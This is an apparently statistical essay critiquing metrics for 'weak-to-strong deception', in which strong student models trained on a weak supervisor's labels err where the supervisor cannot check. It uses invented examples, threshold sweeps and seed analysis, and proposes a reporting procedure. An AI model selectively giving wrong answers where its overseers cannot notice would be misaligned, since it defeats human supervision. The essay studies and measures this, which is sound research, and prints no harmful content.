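The supervisors' standard deviations of 0.123 to 0.129 come from the same table and also need correcting. They match the published variances for PKU-SafeRLHF, but for HH-RLHF the variances imply standard deviations of about 0.16 for the SFT supervisor and 0.22 for the RLHF supervisor. If the scores follow a bell curve, the band from 0.25 to 0.75 would still contain most of these two supervisors' scores, but the shares would be 87% and 74% instead of about 95%.

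### Uses of the metric

Blind-spot deception can still be useful for comparing students that share a supervisor and a test set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the RLHF supervisor's SFT student had a variance of 0.014, while the same supervisor's RLAIF student had a variance of 0.088 and was right only slightly more often. Reinforcement learning apparently made that student much more confident but not much more accurate, which a developer would want to know before relying on its scores. Researchers can measure variance without correct labels, but it only reflects how spread out the scores are, so they can't use it to tell justified confidence from overconfidence.

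Reporting broad and blind-spot deception together is more informative than reporting either alone, because the difference between them is the share of errors on which both models are confidently wrong. A large difference suggests that the cause is the labels or a bias the models share, while a small one suggests something in the student's own training. However, some confident errors may predate the weak labels, because both Llama models are "Instruct" versions, which their developer had already trained to follow instructions. Scoring the original 8B model on the same pairs would identify these errors with little extra work.

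Nobody has yet shown that acting on the warning helps. Osooli and colleagues didn't use student variance to decide when to stop training, which version of a model to keep or which weak labels to discard, so they call it a candidate signal. A trial would also have to check accuracy, because pulling every score towards 0.5 would reduce blind-spot deception to zero without correcting any errors.

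## Comparing the score with what chance and narrow margins predict

Yang and colleagues treat any positive deception score as a sign of the problem, although a single chance flip can make the score positive. To judge how large a score is, we need an estimate of what chance would have produced. The margin by which the reference student chose each answer also matters, since answers chosen by a narrow margin are the easiest to overturn.

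### Base rates and flip rates

In the example of 4,000 inputs, a quarter is slightly too low as a base rate for the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell. Only the 2,800 inputs that the reference student gets right can flip, and 800 of them are in the cell. If all 2,800 were equally likely to flip, the expected score would be 800 ÷ 2,800, or 0.286. The observed score is 120 ÷ 400, or 0.30.

With 400 flips, the standard error of the score is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400), or 0.023, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.255 to 0.345 and includes the base rate of 0.286. Separating 0.30 from 0.286 would take nearly 4,000 flips. For the student with 10 flips, 3 of them in the cell, the interval is roughly 0.11 to 0.60, which rules out very little.

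The flip rate in each cell tells more than the score does.

| Cell | Inputs open to flipping | Flips | Flips expected at an equal rate | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | 880 | 20 | 126 | 2.3% | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| Only the student knows | 800 | 120 | 114 | 15.0% | 12.7% to 17.6% |
| Only the supervisor knows | 220 | 30 | 31 | 13.6% | 9.7% to 18.8% |
| Neither knows | 900 | 230 | 129 | 25.6% | 22.8% to 28.5% |

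The table supports two true statements about inputs where only the student knows the answer. The student shows no excess of errors on them, since 120 flips is close to the expected 114. It also loses correct answers on them at more than six times the rate it does on inputs both models know (15.0% against 2.3%). The first statement compares these inputs with the average over all inputs, and the 230 flips on inputs that neither model knows raise that average. The second holds the student's knowledge fixed and changes only the supervisor's.

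The sixfold comparison is closer to the question Yang and colleagues are asking. The deception score doesn't capture this comparison because it ignores where the other flips fall. The table also shows that on inputs the student doesn't know, the flip rate rises from 13.6% to 25.6% when the supervisor doesn't know them either. So the pattern is not specific to knowledge that the student has and the supervisor lacks.

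*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an earlier paper about replacing an image classifier with a newer one, calls flips of this kind "negative flips". Its negative flip rate is their share of all test inputs, which is 10% here.

All the intervals above account for chance in which inputs ended up in the test set, but not for chance in training. When Goel and colleagues retrained models on the other half of their data, at least 10% of the predictions changed. If a second reference student differed from the first on 10% of the 4,000 inputs and had the same accuracy, it would get 200 inputs wrong that the first got right. That is half as many flips as the two-goal student has, even though the second reference student has no second goal. Researchers could calculate a deception score for this second reference student. If that score were also about 0.30, the second goal might explain how many flips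 the two-goal student has, but not where they fall.

### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing a student's errors with its supervisor's raises a similar problem. Two models that are usually right will agree on most inputs even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction called error consistency. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

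observed overlap = share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong

expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

A κ of 0 means the two models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare image-recognition networks with people. The networks made errors on much the same images as one another, but their κ with people was close to 0 on line drawings.

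Students A and B from the first example illustrate the correction. The supervisor is right on 60% of the pairs and each student on 70%, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.42 + 0.12, or 0.54. Student A agrees with the supervisor on 54 of 100 pairs, so its κ is exactly 0 and its errors bear no relation to the supervisor's. Student B agrees on 80 pairs, which gives a κ of 0.57.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert κ into a rate of copying. Student B's results match what we'd expect from a student that copied the supervisor on about 54% of pairs and answered the rest on its own with 82% accuracy. This doesn't prove that B copied, since the same pairs could be hard for both models for other reasons. The paper also shows that κ can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ. With accuracies of 60% and 70%, the maximum is 0.78, so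 a κ of 0.57 is closer to the maximum than it would be on a scale that ends at 1.

The measure is noisy. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 inputs. They recommend resampling the inputs with replacement many times, recalculating κ each time and reporting the middle 95% of the results. When they applied this procedure to published comparisons of vision models, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant. The same procedure works for a deception score or a flip rate.

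One can use the same formula to check whether flips are associated with the cell. In the 4,000-input example, 120 of the 2,800 open inputs are in the cell and flip, and 1,720 are outside it and don't flip. The observed overlap is 0.657, against an expected 0.653, so κ is 0.01. This agrees with the comparison of 0.30 and 0.286 and has the same limitation, since both average over cells with very different flip rates.

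Goel and colleagues extended κ to use the models' probabilities. Suppose two models put 0.49 and 0.51 on the correct answer. Counting right and wrong answers makes this complete disagreement, although the probabilities are almost identical, and makes 0.51 and 0.99 complete agreement. The extended κ is about a half in both cases. They found that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their errors had overlapped less with the supervisor's before training. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

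A deception score also ignores how close an answer was to 0.5. It counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a flip, but not a fall from 0.99 to 0.51.

### How hesitant labels produce narrow margins

In the example, the student loses far more answers where the supervisor's confidence is low. Narrow margins could explain this, since a student trained on low-confidence labels becomes less confident on those inputs, and any disturbance then flips its low-confidence answers first. This objection to the deception score appears to be unpublished, so it is inferred here from how the training works and from research on other kinds of flip.

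Let d be the margin by which the student's reward for the correct response exceeds its reward for the wrong one. The confidence score is σ(d), which is 0.5 when d = 0. The answer flips only if the second goal lowers d by more than its original value. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the general form of this for image classifiers with any number of classes, and the proof needs no assumptions about the classifier. If a disturbance changes the classifier's choice, the original winner's lead was at most the change in its own score plus the largest change in any other class's score.

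In the reward-model experiments, training moves the reference student's score towards the supervisor's. A label of 0.55 pulls d towards 0.20, a label of 0.75 towards 1.10, and a label of 0.95 towards 2.94. Overturning an answer labelled 0.95 therefore takes a change in d nearly fifteen times as large as the change needed for one labelled 0.55.

The threshold of 0.75 makes this a particular problem for the deception score. If the reference student matched its supervisor perfectly, it would have a margin of at least 1.10 on every supervisor-known input and a smaller margin on every supervisor-unknown input that it got right. Dividing inputs by the supervisor's knowledge would then be the same as dividing them by the student's margin, so a higher flip rate on supervisor-unknown inputs would be unsurprising. Real students don't match their supervisors perfectly, so the two divisions only partly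 coincide.

Narrow margins can also arise with SimPO and DPO, which train the student on the supervisor's labels but not its confidence. If the supervisor labels a certain kind of pair correctly 55% of the time, the other 45% of the labels push the student towards the wrong response and cancel most of the effect of the correct labels.

### Flips with no second goal

Research on small changes to language models supports the idea that narrow margins decide which answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors without training the model towards a new target. Overall accuracy usually moved by no more than two percentage points, yet many individual answers changed. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's correct answers on exam questions and 13.2% of its incorrect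 ones. Before compression, the model's most probable answer led the second most probable by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Answers changed most often where this lead was small.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, kept the models fixed and changed the questions by adding typing errors to French text or leaving out accents and apostrophes. They compared answers by average log-probability per token, which for two options is the same as the confidence score used with SimPO. Answers that changed from right to wrong were concentrated in the quarter of questions with the narrowest margins.

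A third kind of disturbance comes from the software that runs a model. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested shortcuts that speed up a model and should, in theory, leave its output unchanged. The 10% of questions with the narrowest margins accounted for 70% of the resulting flips. Margins predicted these flips with an AUC of 0.89, and they predicted equally well the flips caused by restarting the system or reordering its requests. Storing numbers in 8 bits is a larger disturbance, and the AUC fell to 0.78 because answers to questions with moderate margins flipped too.

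There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to weak-to-strong training. In *Exact on Paper*, output length predicted flips with an AUC of 0.88, almost as well as the margin did, because long outputs tend to contain a narrow choice somewhere. A relationship between margins and flips can therefore partly reflect something else about the input. Also, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that confident answers can flip in extreme cases, for example when the model had relied on a misleading correlation in its data.

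A second goal also differs from rounding errors because it pushes answers in a particular direction. In all 25 combinations of model and compression method that Dutta and colleagues list, compression changed a larger share of the incorrect answers than of the correct ones. The two-goal student in the 4,000-input example changes 14.3% of the reference student's correct answers. If it corrects 150 of the 1,200 wrong ones, it changes 12.5% of those, which is the opposite pattern. Narrow margins could explain which answers are easy to overturn, but something else must push them towards the harmful response.

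### Comparing inputs with similar margins

Comparing flip rates among inputs on which the reference student was about equally sure can separate the effect of the supervisor's knowledge from that of the student's margin. The next table continues the invented example, using only student-known inputs that the reference student gets right. A margin counts as narrow here if the reference student's score is below 0.6.

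| Reference student's margin | Both know | Only the student knows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 14 of 60 flip (23.3%) | 112 of 480 flip (23.3%) |
| Wide | 6 of 820 flip (0.7%) | 8 of 320 flip (2.5%) |
| All | 20 of 880 flip (2.3%) | 120 of 800 flip (15.0%) |

Among inputs with narrow margins, the flip rate is the same whether or not the supervisor knows the answer. The sixfold difference in the bottom row arises mainly because margins are narrow on 60% of the inputs that only the student knows, but on only 7% of those that both models know.

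The rates in the "both know" column show how many flips margins alone would predict in the other cell:

480 × (14 ÷ 60) + 320 × (6 ÷ 820) ≈ 112 + 2 = 114

The student's margins would therefore account for about 114 of the 120 flips in the cell. (The base rate also predicts 114, by coincidence.) This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a flip rate measured on only 60 inputs. The 95% interval for that rate is 14% to 35%, so the predicted number could be from about 70 to 170. A real experiment with these counts could not rule out 50 flips that margins don't explain.

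On wide-margin inputs, the flip rate is more than three times as high when the supervisor doesn't know the answer, and a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. It involves only 8 flips, though, so the next step would be to read all 8. The student knew these answers, gave them by a wide margin after training on weak labels, and still got them wrong when the second goal was added. If a student were selectively giving up accuracy where its supervisor couldn't check, the evidence would be clearest in flips like these.

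### The pair about stealing electricity

Margins make it easier to see how each stage of training affected the results on the pair about stealing electricity. The supervisor, GPT-2, gave the harmless response in that pair a score of 0.43. The other three models are versions of Mistral-7B. For SimPO, d is the difference in average log-probability per token.

| Model | Score | Margin d |
|---|---|---|
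| Ceiling model, trained on correct labels | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Reference student, trained on weak labels | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Two-goal student, trained on weak labels and helpfulness | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Replacing correct labels with GPT-2's labels lowered the margin by about 4.5, and adding helpfulness lowered it by another 0.97. The weak labels therefore account for more than four fifths of the gap in margin between the ceiling model and the two-goal student. Even before helpfulness was added, the student preferred the harmless response by very little.

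On other pairs, a push of the same size would lower a score of 0.75 to 0.53 and a score of 0.99 to 0.97, and neither would count as a flip. If the reference student had been as confident as the ceiling model, the deception score would not have reflected the influence of the helpfulness data on this pair at all.

The narrow margin made the answer easy to overturn, but the change in score was about eight times as large as it needed to be. A change that size would overturn any answer the reference student scored below 0.72. Random variation between training runs seems unlikely to have caused it. The helpfulness data is a more likely cause, since the harmful response gives the user what they asked for.

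The pair comes from the implicit-conflict experiment, so the explicit loss did not affect it. Explicit conflict depends even more directly on narrow margins, because its extra term applies only below 0.5, and a small drop is enough to cross that threshold when the margin is narrow. Yang and colleagues reason similarly about training only on labels the supervisor is confident about. They expect this to solve the problem under explicit conflict, because the student would rarely prefer the harmful response on such pairs, so they mainly tested it under implicit conflict.

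### Why these errors still matter

Even if narrow margins explain how the flips happen, the errors can still do harm. The two-goal student prefers instructions for stealing electricity to a refusal, and a reader couldn't predict this from GPT-2's own answer, whether or not a narrow margin caused it. In each of the 112 narrow-margin flips in the invented example, the strong model gets a question wrong that it was capable of answering correctly.

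If the explanation is right, the problem may also be hard to avoid. Supervisors are hesitant or inconsistent about inputs they don't understand, so their students will tend to have narrow margins on those inputs. Any later change to the student, including a second goal that nobody considers dangerous, would then cause the most errors where the supervisor is least able to notice them, even if the student has no tendency to deceive.

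The choice of remedy depends on the explanation. If students identify their supervisor's weak areas and exploit them, developers would need to prevent or detect that behaviour. If margins are the cause, developers could look for ways to make the student surer of correct answers before adding other goals, though this could also make it surer of wrong ones. Blind-spot deception would include some of those errors, because Osooli and colleagues count only errors that the student makes confidently. Developers could also first check the answers that the reference student held only narrowly, which can be found without correct labels.

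### Growth of the score and of the cell

A stronger student knows more, so the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell is larger and will receive more flips even if nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues found that as students got stronger, the score grew faster than this cell, especially under explicit conflict. They concluded that the larger cell explains only a limited part of the rise in the score, and that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

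The table gives their figures for SimPO students supervised by GPT-2-XL, along with ratios calculated from those figures. Each ratio is the number of flips per input inside the cell divided by the number per input outside it, so a ratio of 1 would mean that flips are equally common inside and outside the cell.

| Student | Cell's share of inputs | Score, explicit conflict | Ratio, explicit | Score, implicit conflict | Ratio, implicit |
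|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.58 | 6.7 | 0.40 | 3.3 |

Chance alone can't account for the Mistral scores. The correct base rate is the cell's share of the inputs that the reference student gets right, which Yang and colleagues don't report. But even if the student were right on every input in the cell and on only half of all inputs, the base rate would be 0.34, and both Mistral scores are higher. Chance could account for OPT-2.7B's explicit score of 0.10, which is barely above the cell's share of 0.08.

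The claim that the score grows faster than the cell depends largely on explicit conflict, where the score increased almost sixfold from the weakest student to the strongest while the cell roughly doubled. Under implicit conflict, both grew by a factor of 2.1. The implicit ratio rises slightly, from 2.7 to 3.3, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the figures are rounded and each student was trained only once. The clearest growth appears under explicit conflict, where narrow margins should matter most because the loss acts only below 0.5.

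Faster growth would not rule out narrow margins either. As the strong model improves, the ceiling model becomes confident on inputs that neither model knew before. The supervisor's labels for those inputs have the same low confidence as before, so a student trained on them may still have narrow margins there. These inputs then move into the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell and keep their high flip rate.

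Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. The reference student gets 4,000 inputs right. Its margin is narrow on 1,000 of them, of which 25% flip, and wide on the other 3,000, of which 1% flip, for a total of 280 flips. With the weaker of two strong models, the cell has 320 inputs, 120 of them with narrow margins. It contains 30 + 2 = 32 flips, so the score is 32/280, or 0.11. With the stronger model, the cell has 680 inputs, 380 of them with narrow margins. It contains 95 + 3 = 98 flips, so the score is 98/280, or 0.35. The cell is roughly twice as large and the score is about three times as high, although the flip rate at each margin is the same.

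As one attempted remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the student only on correct, confident labels. If contradictory labels were the only source of narrow margins, this should have lowered the scores, but it had little effect. This result is some evidence against the simplest version of the margin explanation. However, the filter also removed the kinds of pairs the supervisor finds difficult, so the student had no training on them and may have remained unsure about similar test pairs.

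In another experiment, with reward models, they multiplied the loss on each pair by |2w − 1|, where w is the supervisor's score, so a label of 0.55 counts for a tenth of its normal weight and a label of 0.95 for nine tenths. This also had little effect, but it isn't a good test of the margin explanation, because giving an uncertain label less weight doesn't make the student more confident in the correct answer, and a confidently wrong label of 0.05 keeps nine tenths of its weight.

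The most direct test would compare flip rates at equal margins, as in the invented example. Yang and colleagues plotted the supervisor's and the ceiling model's scores for the inputs that the reference student got right, with the flips marked. The plots don't include the reference student's own score, which is needed to tell how many flips started close to 0.5. The experiments already produce this score for every test input, because it determines which inputs count as flips. The code is public, so adding the score to the plots would require repeating the runs but no new method.

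## Testing how far results depend on thresholds and settings

A deception score depends on where researchers set the confidence threshold, how heavily they weight the second goal, how they calculate confidence and which random seed they use. Changing one of these can raise or lower every score, change the models' ranking, or both. The ranking matters more because the main published claims are comparisons, such as that stronger students have higher scores.

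### The knowledge threshold

Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis with the threshold T at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 as well as 0.75, for reward models and for SimPO students. Individual scores changed slightly, but more capable students still had higher scores with the same supervisor. The flips are the same at every T, so only the sorting into cells changed.

The same threshold T applies to both models. Raising it makes the test harder for the supervisor, which adds inputs to the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell, and harder for the ceiling model, which removes inputs from that cell. These effects can cancel, so the small change in the score's level doesn't show that either model's threshold is unimportant.

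All four values are also well above 0.5, so inputs that the supervisor scores at 0.05 and 0.55 both count as unknown at every one of them. The next table uses two invented students, C and D, to show what this can hide. Each has 400 flips, and the student's threshold stays at 0.75 while the supervisor's changes.

| Supervisor's threshold | C: flips in the cell | C: score | D: flips in the cell | D: score |
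|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.03 | 70 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.13 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 110 | 0.28 | 110 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 128 | 0.32 | 128 | 0.32 |
| 0.85 | 134 | 0.34 | 134 | 0.34 |

At thresholds of 0.70 and above, the students look identical. At 0.25, the cell contains only inputs on which the supervisor is confidently wrong, and D has seven times as many flips there as C. Most of C's flips are on inputs where the supervisor has low confidence. Extending the published sweep down to 0.25 would take no extra training, since the researchers already have the supervisor's score for every test pair.

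### The conflict weight

Under explicit conflict, the weight α sets how strongly the loss rewards harmful preferences. Yang and colleagues compared α = 0.25 with their usual 0.5 for SimPO students, and the larger weight consistently gave higher deception scores. The score is a share of the flips, so the stronger conflict must have changed how the flips were distributed, and presumably also how many there were.

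The loss may explain part of this. All the wrong labels are on supervisor-unknown pairs, and the extra term reinforces them by half at α = 0.5 but only by a quarter at α = 0.25.

For reward models, the weight would provide a sharper test. The balance point of w ÷ 1.5 described earlier, where w is the supervisor's score, becomes w ÷ (1 + α) for other weights. It is below 0.5 only if

w < (1 + α) ÷ 2

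The cutoff is 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 0.625 at α = 0.25. If the loss determines where reward models make their extra errors, lowering α to 0.25 should remove most of the flips on inputs with supervisor scores between 0.625 and 0.75. If those flips remain, the cutoff doesn't explain the extra errors. Yang and colleagues published the comparison of weights only for SimPO, where the student never receives w.

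Implicit conflict has no α, but the amount of helpfulness data plays a similar role. When Yang and colleagues trained students only on correct, confident labels, they cut the helpfulness data to match the number of labels that remained. This kept the two goals in proportion, but it gave these students fewer training pairs in total, so they differed from students trained on unfiltered labels in more than label quality.

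### The constant in the DPO score

For DPO students, the confidence score is σ((S₁ − S₂) ÷ L), where S₁ and S₂ are the total log-probabilities of the correct and the wrong response and L is 50. A pair reaches the threshold when

S₁ − S₂ ≥ L × ln(T ÷ (1 − T))

With L = 50 and T = 0.75, the gap has to be at least 50 × 1.099, or 54.9. Only this product matters, so changing L has the same effect as changing T.

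| Constant L | Gap needed at T = 0.75 | Equivalent threshold with L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 27.5 | 0.63 |
| 39 | 42.8 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 0.75 |
| 79 | 86.8 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 109.9 | 0.90 |

Changing the constant never changes the sign of the gap, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy and flips stay the same, and only the cells change.

Yang and colleagues cite their threshold sweep as evidence that the choice of 50 as the divisor doesn't affect the pattern. The sweep is equivalent to varying the divisor from about 39 to 79, but it covers reward models and SimPO, not DPO. It also leaves out 10, a natural alternative because they trained the DPO students with β = 0.1, which is the same as dividing by 10, although DPO first subtracts the starting model's log-probabilities. Ignoring that subtraction, a pair to which training assigns a probability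 of 0.75 has a published confidence score of only 0.55. The DPO results could therefore count many pairs as unknown even though a model has learned them quite firmly.

### The width of the uncertainty band

Blind-spot deception is the share of a student's errors that are confident while the supervisor is near 0.5. It depends on the distance τ, which Osooli and colleagues varied from 0.10 to 0.49. The table gives their results for the highest-scoring pipeline, RLHF → RLAIF on PKU-SafeRLHF.

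| τ | Student's score must be below | Supervisor's score must be between | Blind-spot deception | Broad deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.477 | 0.736 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.582 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.189 | 0.198 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.027 |

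Blind-spot deception rises and then falls as τ increases. A larger τ widens the supervisor's band, which includes more errors, but it also tightens the condition on the student, which excludes more. Between 0.10 and 0.20 the wider band had the larger effect, and the count rose from 1,115 errors to 1,229. Above 0.20 the count fell because the stricter condition on the student outweighed the wider band.

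Blind-spot deception is zero at τ = 0, where the band is empty, and at τ = 0.5, where the student's score would have to be below zero to count. Any student with positive blind-spot deception between these values must therefore show a rise and a fall as τ increases. For the other seven combinations of pipeline and dataset, blind-spot deception falls across all the published values of τ, so the peaks must lie at 0.20 or lower. The same τ can be near one student's peak and well past another's.

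The level of blind-spot deception depends heavily on τ, but the order of the pipelines within each dataset barely changes. The same pipeline has the highest level at every published value of τ, and the only clear change of order is between two HH-RLHF pipelines with 4 and 7 qualifying errors at τ = 0.40.

The order across datasets is less stable, and this affects the paper's main finding. The rank correlation between student variance and blind-spot deception is 0.929 at τ = 0.25. Recomputed from the published scores, it is 0.69 at τ = 0.10, 0.88 at 0.20 and 0.98 at 0.40. The value at 0.10 is not statistically significant at the 5% level with eight settings, and at 0.40 five of the eight settings have seven or fewer qualifying errors. The rise is expected from the definition, because as τ grows, the band takes in nearly every supervisor score and the metric increasingly measures the spread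 of the student's scores.

On HH-RLHF, which pipeline scores as most deceptive depends on the metric but not on τ. SFT → RLAIF has the highest blind-spot deception at every value of τ tested, while RLHF → RLAIF has the highest broad deception. At τ = 0.10, SFT → RLAIF scores 0.261 on the blind-spot metric and 0.553 on the broad metric, compared with 0.133 and 0.663 for RLHF → RLAIF. A developer choosing between these pipelines would have to decide whether to count errors that the supervisor confidently shares, which a threshold sweep can't settle.

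Using separate distances for the two models would make the results easier to interpret. With the supervisor's band fixed at 0.25 to 0.75, tightening the condition on the student could only lower the score. The score could rise only if the band were deliberately changed.

### Repeating the training

Yang and colleagues report single runs, and Osooli and colleagues report averages of three runs without their spread, so neither set of results shows how much a score would change with a different random seed. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any newly added weights.

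Retraining alone can produce many flips. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. Their figures imply that a model trained with one seed was right and a model trained with another was wrong on 2.6% of inputs for yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10.5% for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 13.0% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test set of 4,000 inputs, these rates would give about 100, 420 and 520 flips, compared with 400 for the two-goal student in the earlier invented example.

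Harmfulness can vary between seeds too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same general instruction data. The model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

The deception score depends on the training seeds of four models: the supervisor, the ceiling model and the two students. A new seed for the ceiling model changes only the cells, and a new seed for either student changes only the flips. A new supervisor seed changes the cells and the weak labels, and the new labels change both students. Repeating only the two-goal student's training would miss most of the variation between seeds.

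The usual confidence interval doesn't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was roughly twice the sampling error for a language model tested on 1,000 items. If the same ratio held for a deception score of 0.30 based on 400 flips, including both sources of error would widen the 95% interval from about 0.255–0.345 to about 0.20–0.40. The ratio may well be different for preference pairs, but there are no published repeat runs to estimate it from.

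A trend can also depend on the random seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error rate of a model trained with one seed fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. With three new seeds, the average stayed at about 0.040 for every size. Yang and colleagues' trend is harder to attribute to a chosen seed, because it appears with several supervisors and under different training methods. But students with the same supervisor share its weak labels, so one unusual supervisor could shift all their scores together.

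Repeating an experiment with new fine-tuning seeds would not show how much the results depend on the pretraining run. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models that differed in their pretraining seed and found that two such models chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Most experiments have only one pretrained version of each model, so a difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 could reflect details of the two pretraining runs as well as a difference in capability.

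### Calibration

A threshold of 0.75 would mean the same thing for every model if their confidence scores were calibrated, meaning that choices made with 0.75 confidence were right 75% of the time. Confidence here is the model's score for the response it chose, so a score of 0.20 for the correct response means a confidence of 0.80 in the wrong one.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group a model's choices by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose one group has 200 choices, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other has 800 choices, with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.02.

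Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the calibration bounds mentioned earlier. For tasks with two answers, they can be written as

|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, a measure of disagreement that is zero when their probabilities are identical. A student that matches its supervisor exactly therefore inherits its calibration error exactly.

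The limit loosens quickly once the models disagree. At D = 0.01 their calibration errors can differ by up to 0.10, and at D = 0.05 by up to 0.22. Yao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.042 for GPT-2-Base trained on correct labels. With D = 0.01, its student could have any ECE from 0 to about 0.14. The theorem is therefore useful for a student that imitates its supervisor, but tells us little about one that has learned to do better.

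Their experiments used the same harmlessness data as Yang and colleagues, with reward models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Training for more passes through the weak labels brought the students closer to their supervisors, as expected from the theorem. Calibration improved, but accuracy fell, and GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than the GPT-2-Base model that supervised it. The number of passes is therefore another setting that can change a deception score. Yang and colleagues used one pass for reward models and SimPO, but three for DPO.

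Larger models also tended to have a higher ECE, which matters for the claim that scores rise with capability. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If larger ceiling models are overconfident, they will reach 0.75 on inputs they know less well. The student-known, supervisor-unknown cell would then grow faster with model size than knowledge does, and the score could grow with it. Trying several values of T wouldn't reveal this, because each value applies to all models.

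A student's calibration may not follow its supervisor's, so researchers need to measure it for each model. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that training a small model to match a large one's probabilities passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), image classifiers trained on blended images were better calibrated than the overconfident model that taught them. The training method also affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO pushes models towards overconfidence because it rewards a strong preference for one response over another rather than accurate probabilities.

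A practical remedy is to set each model's threshold by its measured accuracy. Researchers could set aside some labelled pairs and use them to find the lowest confidence above which a model is right 90% of the time, which might be 0.80 for one model and 0.58 for another. An input would count as known if the model chose the correct response with at least that confidence. The DPO constant would then no longer affect which inputs count as known, because changing it would move the threshold and the scores together. If a model never reaches 90%, as could easily happen with students at chance accuracy, the researchers would report that it has no known inputs by this test.

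### A reporting procedure

These problems suggest a procedure that requires more training runs but no new methods:

1. **Fix the main settings first.** Use labelled validation pairs, separate from the training and test pairs, to choose one threshold for the supervisor and another for the ceiling model. Fix the confidence formula and the conflict weight at the same time, before scoring the test pairs. Burns and colleagues offer a partial precedent. They checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.
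2. **Repeat the whole experiment.** Train all four models with several seeds, including a new supervisor and new weak labels each time. Three runs may be too few: in *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one method scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same mathematics test. Publish each run's result as well as the average.
3. **Train a second reference student in each run.** Its flips show what retraining does without a second goal. Compare it with the two-goal student on the same test pairs, since the choice of test set can affect both. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), changing the data split moved one method's rate of changed predictions by up to 5.6 percentage points, while differences between methods on the same split moved by at most 3.9.
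4. **Report all four cells.** For each cell, give the number of inputs, the number the reference student gets right and the number of flips. Readers can then calculate the deception score, the base rate and the flip rates themselves.
5. **Publish a grid of thresholds.** Vary the supervisor's threshold and the student's separately, and include supervisor thresholds of 0.50 and 0.25. For blind-spot deception, vary the supervisor's band and the condition on the student in the same way.

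The last table is such a grid for the invented student D. Each entry gives the flips in the student-known, supervisor-unknown cell and how many of that cell's inputs the reference student gets right.

| Supervisor-unknown if below | Student-known from 0.60 | Student-known from 0.75 | Student-known from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 155 of 1,000 (16%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 80 of 520 (15%) |
| 0.50 | 125 of 570 (22%) | 100 of 450 (22%) | 70 of 310 (23%) |
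| 0.25 | 85 of 260 (33%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |

With 400 flips in total, D's deception score can range from 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the pair of thresholds. The flip rates barely change with the student's threshold, but they more than double when the cell includes only inputs on which the supervisor is confidently wrong.

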